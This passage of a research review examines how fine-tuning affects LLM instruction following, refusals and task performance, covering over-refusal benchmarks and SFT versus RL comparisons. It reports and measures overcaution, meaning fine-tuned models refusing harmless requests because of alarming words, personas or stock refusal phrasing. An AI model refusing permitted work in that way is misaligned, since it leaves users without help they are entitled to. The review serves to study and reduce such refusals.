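Some decline is inevitable, because each new rule is another chance to fail. If a model follows each rule independently with probability p, it follows all N rules with probability p^N. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote perfect essays 93.8% of the time with 10 rules, which implies that p is about 99.4% and predicts 77% perfect essays at 40 rules and 60% at 80. It actually managed 23.8% and zero, so either it followed individual rules less reliably as the list grew, or the rules became harder to satisfy together, since it is difficult to fit dozens of required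 words into an essay of fixed length.

Compliance collapsed whether the rules were written as plain text, markdown (simple markup for headings and lists), prose or a table. With 160 rules, moving them between the user's message and the system prompt (a separate block of standing instructions) changed the share followed by up to 8.7 points, helping some models and hurting others. Eliav recommends splitting long lists across several turns or checking the output separately, but has not yet tested whether this restores compliance.

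### Declining to answer near the limit

Eliav's second experiment used an invented encyclopedia of star systems, guilds and creatures, so no model could answer from memory. Some questions asked for a fact in the text, some asked for a fact missing from it, and others stated a false figure and asked whether it was right. The models never invented a missing fact in 5,760 answers, and they rarely agreed with a false figure. Instead, as the text grew longer, they more often declined to say whether the figure was right. The table shows how often they declined.

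| Model | 2K tokens | 64K | 128K | 256K | 512K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 70.4% | 89.6% | not tested | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15.4% | 31.7% | 21.7% | 57.9% | 78.8% |
| Qwen 27B | 0.8% | 12.5% | 36.2% | not tested | not tested |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.4% | 0.4% | 4.2% | 35.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen 35B | 3.8% | 8.8% | 15.4% | not tested | not tested |

Only the two Claude models reached 79% to 90%, while the other three peaked between 15% and 36%. The perfect record on missing facts is also limited evidence of reliability, because declining was the right answer there and a model that declined every question would have matched it.

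At 64K tokens, every model answered at least 98% of the plain factual questions correctly, yet Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 70.4% of the questions with a false figure, so trouble finding the facts does not fully explain these refusals. Something about being asked to confirm a wrong claim in a long text made it decline. These refusals also seem different from turning down a request as inappropriate. Three-quarters of Claude Sonnet 5's failed answers to plain factual questions at 512K tokens in the markdown version were statements that it had insufficient information.

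Eliav suggests that training may have taught models to abstain when unsure by penalizing confident mistakes. The experiment included no base models, so it can't show whether fine-tuning caused the refusals. Eliav proposes asking a base model and its own fine-tuned version the same questions about the same text. Fine-tuning would be the likelier cause if the base model declined much less often near its limit, but if both declined about equally often, the likelier cause would be how models handle very long texts.

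Such a test would need solved examples at the start of the prompt: one that confirms a true figure, one that corrects a false figure and one that answers "not stated". Otherwise, a base model might never answer "not stated" simply because it hadn't seen an example of that answer. The fine-tuned model should receive the same examples, with and without its template. Both models should also answer the same questions at every length, as Eliav's models did, so that the effect of harder questions in longer texts isn't mistaken for an effect of length.

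## Do fine-tuned models refuse harmless requests, and is an unusual format a cause?

Fine-tuned models refuse some harmless requests, while base models seldom refuse anything. The refusal rate depends mainly on the developer and the model generation. On one set of borderline prompts, it fell from 96% for the largest Llama 2 model to 3% for a Llama 3.1 model of the same size. The best-documented trigger is alarming vocabulary, such as "kill" in a question about software. There is much less evidence on whether an unusual format affects refusals, and it is mixed.

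### Pairing harmless prompts with harmful ones

A test of over-refusal also needs requests that the model should refuse, because a model that answers everything would pass a test made only of harmless ones. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, and 200 harmful counterparts that differ as little as possible. For example, it pairs a question about killing a Python process with one about killing a person. The harmless questions involve words with two meanings, figures of speech, video games, definitions and historical events.

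The researchers read every answer and separated full refusals from partial ones. An answer counted as a partial refusal if, for example, it objected to "killing time" at an airport and then suggested ways to pass the time. The table shows both kinds.

| Model | Harmless: full | Harmless: partial | Harmful: full | Harmful: partial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, original system prompt | 38% | 21.6% | 99.5% | 0.5% |
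| Llama 2 70B, no system prompt | 14% | 15.6% | 97.5% | 2.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.8% | 0.8% | 23.5% | 12.5% |
| Mistral 7B, safety system prompt | 9.6% | 9.2% | 87.5% | 9% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 2% | 97.5% | 2% |

A rough measure of a model's judgment is its full-refusal rate on harmful prompts minus its full-refusal rate on harmless ones. A model that ignores what the request is about would score zero. GPT-4 scores 91 points, Llama 2 with its system prompt scores 61.5, and Mistral without a system prompt scores 22.7. The measure treats refusing a harmless prompt and failing to refuse a harmful one as equally bad, although a developer may reasonably accept some over-refusal to prevent harmful answers.

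Röttger and colleagues attribute over-refusal to certain words. With its system prompt, Llama 2 fully refused 24 of 25 questions that placed an alarming word in a safe setting such as a video game, often after acknowledging the setting. If "killing" appeared mostly in harmful requests during safety training, the model may have learned to refuse because of the word itself. They could not check this because the training data are not public. The system prompt also causes much of Llama 2's over-refusal. Removing it without changing the weights cut full refusals from 38% to 14%.

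Measured refusal rates also depend on how researchers detect refusals. When a program searched for phrases such as "I'm sorry", it mistakenly counted, for example, an answer that began "I'm sorry to hear about your hamster". GPT-4's refusal rate on harmless prompts was 13.2% by this method, compared with 8.4% when responses were checked by hand.

### Harder prompts and newer models

Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) say in *OR-Bench* that XSTest had become too easy for models such as Llama 3 70B. They had a language model rewrite harmful prompts as harmless ones on similar subjects, then kept the 80,000 that a majority of three other models judged safe. A hard subset contains about 1,000 of these prompts that several leading models had refused, and a separate set of 600 harmful prompts serves as a check.

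On the hard subset, the refusal rate of the 70-billion-parameter Llama models fell from 96.0% in Llama 2 to 37.7% in Llama 3 and 3.0% in Llama 3.1. Gemma's rose from 26.3% for the first 7-billion-parameter model to 80.0% for Gemma 2 9B. Three Mistral models refused 10% to 14% of requests, and three Qwen 1.5 models refused 39% to 51%.

These rates overstate refusals in ordinary use, because the subset consists of prompts that models had already refused. It may also contain many harmful prompts mislabeled as harmless, since models are most likely to refuse those. Cui and colleagues estimate that up to 1.8% of the prompts that passed their check could be harmful, or about 1,450 of the 80,000, which is more than the whole hard subset. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) uses 962 manually filtered OR-Bench prompts and 214 prompts from XSTest.

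Across 32 models, Cui and colleagues found that models that refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones (rank correlation 0.89). Newer models fit this pattern less well. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, took harmful prompts from two existing collections, removed the words that made them harmful, and filled the gaps with either harmful or harmless words. Each harmless prompt therefore has nearly the same sentence structure as a harmful one. The table shows averages over translations into as many as 60 languages.

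| Fine-tuned model | Harmless refused, set 1 | Harmless refused, set 2 | Harmful answered, set 1 | Harmful answered, set 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 3.5% | 17.0% | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 31.8% | 45.1% | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 3.2% | 7.5% | 4.2% | 3.2% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 4.6% | 6.1% | 13.7% | 10.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7.7% | 12.8% | 5.3% | 5.6% |
| Apertus-70B | 5.3% | 7.5% | 13.0% | 14.2% |
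| Apertus-1.5-8B | 25.1% | 29.6% | 1.9% | 2.8% |

Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-20B both answered at most 0.5% of the harmful prompts, but GPT-OSS refused far more of the harmless ones. A model can evidently be this strict with harmful requests without refusing so many harmless ones. Some of GPT-OSS's refusals of "harmless" prompts may have been justified, because the human raters agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels. Gemma 4's low rates also call for some caution, because the same model wrote the words that filled the gaps.

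### Why a base model seldom refuses

In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) tested three base models before and after safety training. They trained each model on 16,000 ordinary prompts and 4,000 safety prompts, once with plain SFT and once with SFT on answers that include reasoning about whether the request is harmful. The harmless test prompts came from XSTest and the harmful ones from a separate test.

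| Model and training | Harmless refused | Harmful answered |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 6.0% | 65.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SFT | 59.6% | 34.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SFT with reasoning | 42.8% | 6.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B, base | 0.4% | 72.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B, SFT | 36.0% | 31.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B, SFT with reasoning | 0.8% | 7.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, base | 17.2% | 33.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, SFT | 62.4% | 7.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, SFT with reasoning | 24.0% | 4.3% |

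The base Gemma model had the lowest over-refusal rate, but it also gave harmful answers to 72.1% of the harmful prompts. Its low rate reflects a general lack of refusals, not an ability to tell harmless requests from harmful ones. The rate also does not show that the model was helpful, because Nguyen and colleagues detected refusals by searching for typical phrases. A base model that responded to a question with five more questions would count as not refusing.

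Gemma's result after SFT with reasoning is much better evidence of judgment, because the model refused only 0.8% of harmless prompts while giving far fewer harmful answers than before. The other two models refused many more harmless prompts than Gemma after training on the same data, so the outcome depends on the starting model as well as the training. These were also small experimental runs, and Meta's own fine-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B refuses far fewer of the XSTest questions than the versions trained in them.

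### Persona, task and wording

*No for Some, Yes for Others* (Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) provides the main evidence on whether the form of a request affects refusals. In the study, 16 fine-tuned models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, how polite a text is, or how offensive it is. These classification tasks resemble the K7 and Q2 sorting task more than a chat question does. Most prompts asked how a member of one of 15 groups, such as a woman or a Muslim person, would label the text.

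Each prompt used one of nine wordings, made from three phrasings at three levels of strictness. The loosest level didn't specify the form of the answer, the next asked for only the label, and the strictest also required the model to pick one of the options. Testing every combination would have been too expensive, so the researchers drew ten random combinations of group and wording for each text, or about 127,000 prompts per model.

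| Generation | Sizes | Politeness: refused | Offensiveness: refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 7B, 13B | 30.1%, 35.7% | 76.5%, 87.4% |
| Llama 3 | 8B | 1.6% | 23.5% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8B | 0.2% | 6.1% |
| Llama 3.2 | 1B, 3B | 0.1%, 0% | 1.9%, 0.1% |
| Qwen 1.5 | 7B, 32B | 0.0%, 11.9% | 0.4%, 17.3% |
| Qwen 2 | 7B | 0.2% | 2.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7B, 32B | 0%, 0% | 0.2%, 0% |
| Gemma | 2B, 7B | 0.0%, 0.0% | 0.2%, 0.2% |
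| Gemma 2 | 2B, 9B, 27B | 0.7%, 7.7%, 2.0% | 2.2%, 13.2%, 3.8% |

As in OR-Bench, refusals fell sharply from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1 but rose from Gemma to Gemma 2. On the sentence-logic task, only the Llama 2 models refused more than 0.2% of the time.

The choice of model affected refusals most, followed by the task, the persona and the wording. A regression estimated these effects on the odds of refusal, p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of refusal. The odds were about 64 times as high for offensiveness as for sentence logic, and about 14 times as high when the prompt asked about a Black person as when it asked about an atheist. Asking for only the label lowered the odds by 77% to 86% compared with the first open wording.

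Removing the persona reduced refusals on the offensiveness task from 17.3% to zero for Qwen1.5-32B and from 23.5% to 9.4% for Llama 3 8B. But some of the refusals with a persona are defensible, because a prompt about what a Black person would find offensive invites a generalization about a whole group.

A strict answer format went with far fewer refusals in some models but more in the Llama 2 models, a split that the average effect of wording hides. On the offensiveness task, Llama 3 8B refused 54.6% of the prompts that left the answer open and, judging by its overall rate, only about 8% of those that asked for a label. Gemma 2 9B refused 39.7% of the open prompts and Qwen1.5-32B refused 52.0%, but both refused less than 1% of the label-only ones. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model refused 60.9% of the open prompts and about 84% of the label-only ones, and the 13-billion-parameter model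 refused 74.3% and about 94%.

The counting method may have inflated the refusal rates for open prompts. The program counted any answer that began with "No," as a refusal, and two of the three phrasings were questions of the form "Would a Muslim person classify this text as offensive or not offensive?" A model might reply, "No, a Muslim person would not find this offensive." The third phrasing was less like a yes-or-no question, and it reduced the odds of a refusal about as much as asking for only the label did. The prompts without a persona were worded as commands, so the counting method may also exaggerate the effect of personas.

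### How the refusals in the training data are written

A refusal in training data usually opens with a stock statement, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", followed by a reason. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) tested whether this structure makes models refuse harmless requests. They fine-tuned four base models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 refusals, and changed only how the refusals were written. The table shows the share of harmless but alarming-sounding prompts that each fine-tuned model answered.

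| Refusals in the training data | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock statement, then reason | 40% | 52% | 48% | 47% |
| Stock statement only | 46% | 55% | 54% | 42% |
| One of 15 varied statements, then reason | 55% | 63% | 48% | 55% |
| "Thank you for asking!", then reason | 45% | 52% | 55% | 65% |
| Reason only | 65% | 76% | 68% | 71% |
| Reason that names the requested action | 75% | 84% | 73% | 76% |

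Removing the statement raised the share of harmless prompts answered by 20 to 25 percentage points. Safety declined only slightly. No model in the table answered more than 10% of the prompts in either harmful set, although removing the statement raised Mistral's rate on one set from 0% to 6%. Scores on general tests of knowledge and reasoning showed no consistent change.

In Llama and Mistral, the polite opening "Thank you for asking!" did nearly as much damage as the stock refusal, even though the phrase itself is not a refusal. Only the refusals in the training data began with it, so it came to signal that a reason for refusing would follow. A fixed opening apparently lets a model commit to refusing in its first few words, before it has made much use of the rest of the request.

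Kim and Kim also linked this effect to particular words. They added the stock statement only to the roughly 51 refusals whose prompts contained a chosen word. When the word was "shoot", Llama answered 72% of harmless questions about shooting, such as where to shoot a good photo, down from 88%. Its answer rate for harmless questions about drugs, killing and stealing hardly changed. The rate for questions about money, however, fell whichever word the researchers chose.

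The difference grew with more training data. After training on 2,048 refusals that contained only a stock statement, Llama answered 18% of the harmless prompts, compared with 66% when the refusals contained only reasons. However, an answer counted as a refusal if it included any disclaimer, even if the requested information followed. Part of the gap may therefore come from responses that gave the information after an apology.

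Base models can also refuse harmless requests, and how often they do depends on the examples in their prompt. Kim and Kim gave the base Llama a prompt with several sample conversations. It answered 59% of the harmless requests when the sample refusals had a stock statement and a reason, and 83% when they had only a reason.

### Comparing the families

Kim and Kim also tested the developers' own fine-tuned versions of the same four models. None of these studies measured general helpfulness, format compliance and refusal together. İrsoy and colleagues' few-shot scores are the nearest substitute for a measure of helpfulness, and Hwang and colleagues' chess test is the nearest for format compliance. In the table, arrows run from the base model to the fine-tuned one, and the last column gives results on two sets of harmful prompts.

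| Model | Few-shot score | Chess choice correct | Harmless answered | Harmful answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.3 → 61.2 | 12.7% → 52.4% | 83% | 7%, 4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 57.6 → 58.2 | not tested | 74% | 3%, 4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | not tested | 42.7% → 52.0% | 90% | 13%, 25% |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 57.1 → 58.9 | not tested | 89% | 69%, 78% |

Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 refuses too rarely, complying with roughly 70% of one set of harmful prompts and even more of the other. This did not make it more helpful with harmless prompts, since Qwen2.5-7B answered about as many of those and far fewer of the harmful ones.

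Llama and Mistral show similar few-shot gains but treat harmful requests very differently, so accuracy on ordinary tasks is a poor guide to refusal. The data are not enough to rank the models on format compliance. The chess test covers only two of the four models and required only a choice between two moves. The results for the newer models that Neuwinger and colleagues tested cover only refusals by the fine-tuned versions.

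The results for Llama also complicate the explanation based on stock statements. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *You Shouldn't Have Asked* that 77% of the fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B's refusals gave no reason. Yet this model answered 83% of the harmless prompts in the table, about twice as many as the Llama that Kim and Kim trained on stock statements with reasons. Meta's much larger training set may have included enough harmless requests with alarming words to prevent the problem.

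### Testing the format separately

Neuwinger and colleagues come closest to testing an unusual format on requests that sound dangerous. When they placed harmless prompts inside unusual framings, six of the eight models refused more often than they did with plain prompts, one of them only slightly. But people also use such framings to disguise harmful requests, so the models may have reacted to apparent bad intent rather than the format.

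None of these studies varies harmlessness and format together in both the base and fine-tuned versions of a model. Such an experiment could present each question from XSTest's pairs in several formats, such as a plain question, the last item in a series of solved examples, and an entry in a data file that requires an answer in JSON. The sorting task would not work here because printing K7 or Q2 helps nobody do harm, so its harmful version would have no clear right answer.

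As with long prompts, both models would receive the same text, with solved examples in every format, and the fine-tuned model would also receive it in its chat template. None of the examples should contain a refusal, given how strongly sample refusals affected the base Llama. People would then sort the outputs into answers, refusals and other invalid text. The effect of interest is

(F_unusual − F_plain) − (B_unusual − B_plain)

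where F and B are the fine-tuned and base models' refusal rates on harmless prompts. Suppose the fine-tuned model's rate rises from 4% to 10% in the unusual format and the base model's from 1% to 2%. The effect is 5 points. With 250 separate prompts in each of the four conditions, the 95% margin is also about 5 points, so XSTest alone might be too small to detect it. With 1,000 prompts per condition, the margin falls to about 2.5 points. The harmful questions would need the same treatment, because a format that lowers refusals of harmless and harmful requests alike has not improved the model's judgment.

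## Do the losses come from supervised fine-tuning or from reinforcement learning?

Either stage can cause losses, and the evidence doesn't show that one is generally to blame. In OpenAI's InstructGPT models, reinforcement learning seemed to cause most of the losses at the largest size, while supervised fine-tuning seemed to cause most of them at the smaller sizes. In a 2026 comparison, supervised fine-tuning changed models much more than reinforcement learning did. The content of the training data and the behavior that the reward covers seem to matter more than the method.

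### InstructGPT and the alignment tax

Ouyang and colleagues tested GPT-3 and its fine-tuned versions on standard tasks, with solved examples in the prompt. They called the reinforcement learning models PPO, after the algorithm that updated the weights. The table shows the results for the models with 175 billion parameters. SQuADv2 and DROP are reading tests scored by F1, and RTE tests whether a model can tell if a conclusion follows from a passage. The translation score measures overlap with a reference translation. The models in the last column also kept training on GPT-3's original data.

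| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO with pretraining data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 | 69.75 | 65.90 | 51.95 | 69.93 |
| DROP | 35.27 | 35.85 | 27.78 | 33.34 |
| French to English | 39.93 | 35.07 | 26.58 | 36.76 |
| RTE | 61.4 | 70.0 | 71.1 | 76.5 |

Researchers use the term alignment tax for performance on other tasks that a model loses when developers fine-tune it for helpfulness or safety. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, define it as

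alignment tax = score before fine-tuning − score after fine-tuning

The PPO model scores 17.8 points lower than the base model on SQuADv2 but 9.7 points higher on RTE. Ouyang and colleagues wanted to keep such losses small because large ones give people a reason to use unaligned models that are more capable.

Most of the losses in the table seem to come from reinforcement learning, but the smaller models show a different pattern. These are the SQuADv2 scores at all three sizes.

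| Parameters | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO with pretraining data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 58.86 | 46.62 | 48.11 | 58.33 |
| 6 billion | 62.33 | 53.91 | 52.34 | 63.78 |
| 175 billion | 69.75 | 65.90 | 51.95 | 69.93 |

The smallest SFT model scored 12 points below GPT-3, and the PPO model of the same size scored slightly higher than the SFT model. In translation, the two smaller SFT models had already lost about two-thirds as much as the PPO models of the same sizes.

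The prompt also affects which stage looks responsible. With solved examples in the prompt, the largest SFT model did as well as GPT-3 on DROP. Without them, GPT-3 scored 27.53, the SFT model 15.79 and the PPO model 13.08, so most of the loss was already present after SFT. The examples may have helped the SFT model by showing it how short an answer should be, since extra words lower the F1 score.

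Subtracting the SFT score from the PPO score does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because the PPO models started from different SFT models than the ones in these tables. The SFT models in the tables went through their training data 16 times, while the starting models went through the data twice and also trained on some of GPT-3's original training text. Ouyang and colleagues did not publish test scores for the starting models. The last two columns are easier to compare because both kinds of PPO model had the same starting point and number of training episodes.

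### Why pretraining data helped more than a stronger penalty

The models in the last column learned from two kinds of text at once. In the notation of the first section, their training maximized

E[ r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) ] + γ E[ log π(z) ]

The first term is the usual RLHF objective, with reward r and KL penalty weight β. In the second, z is a passage from GPT-3's original training data, and γ is the weight on predicting it. Ouyang and colleagues set β to 0.02 and γ to 27.8. They used eight pretraining passages for every reinforcement learning episode and added the two training signals together in each update. Including the second term hardly changed how much graders liked the answers, but it doubled the training time.

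The researchers tried a simpler remedy on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, which was to increase the weight of the KL penalty that already holds the model near its starting point. They used no pretraining data in this test and measured the penalty against the original GPT-3. Even a weight of 2.0, 100 times the default, did not fully restore the SQuADv2 and DROP scores, and it greatly lowered the reward. With the pretraining data, setting γ to 20 or more restored both scores.

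The likely reason is that the two terms apply to different text. The penalty compares the models only on answers to customers' prompts, so it doesn't directly measure whether the model can still answer questions about a DROP passage. PPO also started from an SFT model, so the penalty could undo any earlier damage only through prompts that might have little to do with the damaged skill. The pretraining passages cover a much wider range of text.

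Even with pretraining data, longer training brought back some of the drop in performance. When the researchers doubled the number of episodes for the 1.3-billion-parameter model, its scores on DROP and SQuADv2 started above GPT-3's and ended slightly below.

### A 2026 comparison with the opposite ranking

In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) took four already fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters and trained each one further on math problems or programming tasks. They used either supervised fine-tuning, which taught the models to reproduce reference solutions, or reinforcement learning, which rewarded them for correct math answers or for the share of software tests their code passed. The researchers then measured 15 aspects of the models' behavior outside these tasks.

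SFT moved scores by an average of 4.96 points across the 60 combinations of model and behavior, and reinforcement learning moved them by 1.53. SFT clearly shifted 18 of the 60 scores and reinforcement learning shifted three, based on a statistical test with a five-point margin.

SFT had its largest effects on safety and on what the study calls controllability, meaning the preferences a model expresses in multiple-choice questions, for instance about accepting correction or gaining power. IFEval, a separate measure, is the only one of the 15 that directly tests whether a model keeps to a format. SFT on math lowered Qwen2.5-3B's IFEval score by 7.4 points at the first checkpoint and by 11.8 at the last.

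The averages include both gains and losses, so a shift of 4.96 points does not mean that scores fell by that much. SFT raised 28 scores and lowered 30, and its benefits and harms were about equal on average.

The two methods also used different settings. SFT used two to four times the learning rate of reinforcement learning and more than twice as many update steps. It had no KL penalty, while reinforcement learning had a small one. Elcock and colleagues gave both methods similar amounts of data but ran each combination only once. Some of the difference between the methods may therefore come from the settings or from chance.

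The researchers isolated the effect of the KL penalty better in a further experiment, where they added it to SFT for two of the models and kept the learning rate and number of passes the same. The average shift fell from 4.68 points with no penalty to 2.29 with a penalty weight of 0.5. But the penalty also reversed some improvements, because it pulls a model toward its earlier behavior whether or not that behavior was better.

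### Why the two studies disagree

InstructGPT's reward model scored the whole reply, so tone, length and any other feature graders liked could affect the score. Elcock and colleagues instead used automatic checks that test only whether the solution works, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its general behavior.

Their reinforcement learning method also stops adjusting a model on problems it always solves. The model makes 16 attempts at each problem, and the training signal for an attempt is

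A = (reward for the attempt − average reward for the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose 12 of 16 attempts are right and earn 1 point each, while the other four earn nothing. The average is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt gets a signal of 0.58 and each wrong one gets −1.73. If all 16 are right, every attempt scores the average, so the reward produces no signal. SFT still pushes the model toward the exact wording and layout of the reference solution, even when the model can already solve the problem in its own way.

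The SFT data differed too. InstructGPT's contractors wrote answers to a broad range of requests, whereas Elcock and colleagues trained each model on solutions to one kind of problem. Narrow data could plausibly disturb unrelated behavior more than broad data would.

The studies also measured change from different starting points. Ouyang and colleagues started from a base model and tested abilities it had learned from web text. Elcock and colleagues started from assistants and measured how far these models moved from their existing behavior. If an assistant had already lost an ability during its original fine-tuning, the baseline would already include that loss. The later study can therefore show how to adapt an assistant with little change to its existing behavior, but not which stage causes losses relative to the base model.

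### Does training for reasoning weaken instruction following?

A reward for correct answers alone doesn't penalize a model for ignoring the requested format. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) introduced MathIF to test whether this affects instruction following. MathIF has 420 math problems, each with one to three added instructions that a program can check, such as using no commas, answering in Chinese or ending with an exact phrase. The main score is the share of responses that follow every instruction, whether or not the math is right.

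Fu and colleagues tested 23 reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer. The best, Qwen3-14B, followed all the instructions 50.7% of the time. They also trained several base models themselves. The table follows one of these, Qwen2.5-7B, from its base version through SFT and reinforcement learning, with math accuracy averaged over separate tests.

| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | Followed all instructions | Math accuracy |
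|---|---|---|
| Base model | 15.95% | 13.59% |
| SFT | 7.86% | 23.10% |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 7.62% | 32.82% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 10.48% | 28.39% |
| Reinforcement learning only, with a format reward | 14.52% | 24.80% |

SFT halved the rate of instruction following. Adding reinforcement learning then raised math accuracy by almost ten points, but the number of fully compliant responses fell only from 33 to 32. Reinforcement learning without SFT seems to have done less damage than SFT, but the 2.6-point gap is within the 95% margin of about 4 points. The format reward in the last row was for separating the reasoning from the answer and did not depend on the user's instructions.

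The other three models the researchers trained, all from the Qwen2.5 series, give only weak support. Their scores all stayed within 2.2 points of the base model's, and sampling error could explain differences that small.

The comparison between SFT and reinforcement learning also varies the training data along with the method. For SFT, Fu and colleagues used 18,000 solutions written by another reasoning model, QwQ-32B. For reinforcement learning, the model wrote its own solutions to problems drawn from a set of about 40,000. Neither dataset included the broad range of requests that developers use to train an ordinary assistant.

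Long reasoning may be part of the cause. When the researchers made a small model keep reasoning by adding the word "Wait" each time it was about to stop, it followed fewer instructions. They also trained this model further with reinforcement learning, using different limits on response length. With a limit of 8,000 tokens instead of 1,000, its math accuracy was higher (39.8% versus 28.7%), but it followed all the instructions less often (14.3% versus 19.1% of the time). The drop in instruction following is about as large as its margin of error, so this result is only suggestive.

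Repeating the instructions at the end of the reasoning had a clearer effect. Qwen3-32B's score rose from 43.8% to 59.3%, so the model could have followed many of the instructions it had neglected. But the share of problems it solved correctly fell from 70.0% to 63.8%.

*ReasonIF* (2025) tests whether models follow instructions about their reasoning, such as which language, format or length to use. The best open-weight model tested followed them in fewer than 25% of its reasoning traces, and compliance was lower on harder problems. These results show a weakness in finished reasoning models but don't identify which training stage caused it.

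### When the reward includes the format

Pyatkin and colleagues' constraint training showed that reinforcement learning can improve format-following if the model is rewarded for it. Ettinger and colleagues published scores for successive versions of Olmo 3 Think, a reasoning model. About 29% of its reinforcement learning prompts contained exact constraints, and the model earned a reward on these prompts only if it met every constraint. The table shows scores for the 32-billion-parameter model, starting after SFT because the developers used a different set of tests for base models.

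| Test | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Longer reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (familiar constraints) | 83.9 | 80.6 | 89.0 | 93.8 |
| IFBench (unfamiliar constraints) | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (general requests) | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |
| PopQA (factual knowledge) | 33.1 | 37.0 | 31.9 | 30.9 |

The last two columns differ mainly in the length of training. Ettinger and colleagues continued the same run on the same data from 750 to 2,300 steps. This raised the score on IFBench, which tests one kind of instruction following, by 20.5 points, but lowered the score on AlpacaEval 2, which measures general answer quality, by 5.1 points.

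The developers used no KL penalty in this stage, whereas the previous generation's 32-billion-parameter model was trained with a penalty weight of 0.1, according to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025). Evidently, a model can get better at keeping to a format even when its training includes no KL penalty.

DPO lowered the IFEval score by 3.3 points here and by 2.0 points in the 7-billion-parameter version, but Pyatkin and colleagues reported that it raised Tulu 3's score by 8.3 points. The preference data may explain the difference. Olmo 3 Think's developers paired reasoning from a strong model with reasoning from a much weaker one, while Tulu 3's developers had a language model judge answers from a variety of models. Tulu 3 also started from a lower score, so it had more room to improve.

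The choice of SFT data can matter even more. In trials on an earlier OLMo 2 model, Ettinger and colleagues started with 100,000 reasoning examples, then added as many as 100,000 examples of another kind.

| SFT data | IFEval |
|---|---|
| Reasoning examples only | 35.7 |
| With safety examples added | 40.9 |
| With ordinary conversations added | 48.8 |
| With examples of exact constraints added | 70.4 |

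All four models went through SFT, yet their scores differ by up to 34.7 points. Some of the gain over the first row may come from training on more examples. But the additions were roughly similar in size, so the 29.5-point gap between the second and fourth rows is probably due mostly to the content of the added examples.

### Comparing methods on the same data

Sun and colleagues come closer to separating the effect of the training method from that of the data. They further trained two fine-tuned models on a 10,000-sample safety dataset, using SFT, DPO (which shares RLHF's objective) or both. The table shows IFEval scores.

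| Model | Before | SFT | DPO | SFT, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.28 | 57.12 | 41.22 | 43.25 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.33 | 57.30 | 63.22 | 51.94 |

DPO lowered Llama's score by 26 points but Qwen's by only one, while SFT lowered Llama's by ten and Qwen's by seven, so which method did more harm depended on the model. The last column also reflects more training than the other two. In the cultural-values experiment by Dierking and colleagues, SFT, DPO and RLHF could each make a model hard to steer.

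The researchers also tried mixing in general training data, as Ouyang and colleagues had. After SFT and DPO, this raised Llama's IFEval score from 43.25 to 59.15 and Qwen's from 51.94 to 56.93. But Llama's safety score on WildChat, a set of real user conversations, fell from 59.4 to 17.6. General data can therefore weaken the effect of the other training, though it had little effect on how graders rated InstructGPT.

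Their own remedy instead estimates which weight changes would affect performance on small sets of helpfulness and truthfulness examples, then removes those directions from each safety update. If a safety update is (3, 4) and the protected direction is (1, 0), the update becomes (0, 4). With this method, the IFEval scores after SFT and DPO were 57.67 for Llama and 63.96 for Qwen. Llama's WildChat safety score still fell, but only to 45.8. For SFT, the method increased training time by about 60%. The protection is approximate because the method assumes that each update is small and that the reference examples represent the abilities worth keeping.

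### What released checkpoints can isolate

Partial adaptation blends the base and fine-tuned weights, which scales the combined effect of both stages, so it can't separate them. Checkpoints from each stage are more useful. Laubrock compared them in two models and found that SFT was the stage that changed how the models judged whether a person or an AI had written a German text. Combining the lower layers of one checkpoint with the upper layers of another showed that the weight changes responsible were mainly in the early layers. This evidence concerns one kind of judgment, so it does not show where models lose the ability to follow a format.

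Checkpoint names can also be misleading. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) describes how 13 Olmo 3 models with 7 billion parameters were derived from one another. The SFT version of the ordinary assistant started from the SFT version of the reasoning model rather than from the base model, then trained on about 2.2 million examples with different content. Comparing it with the base model therefore measures the combined effect of two rounds of SFT, the first for reasoning.

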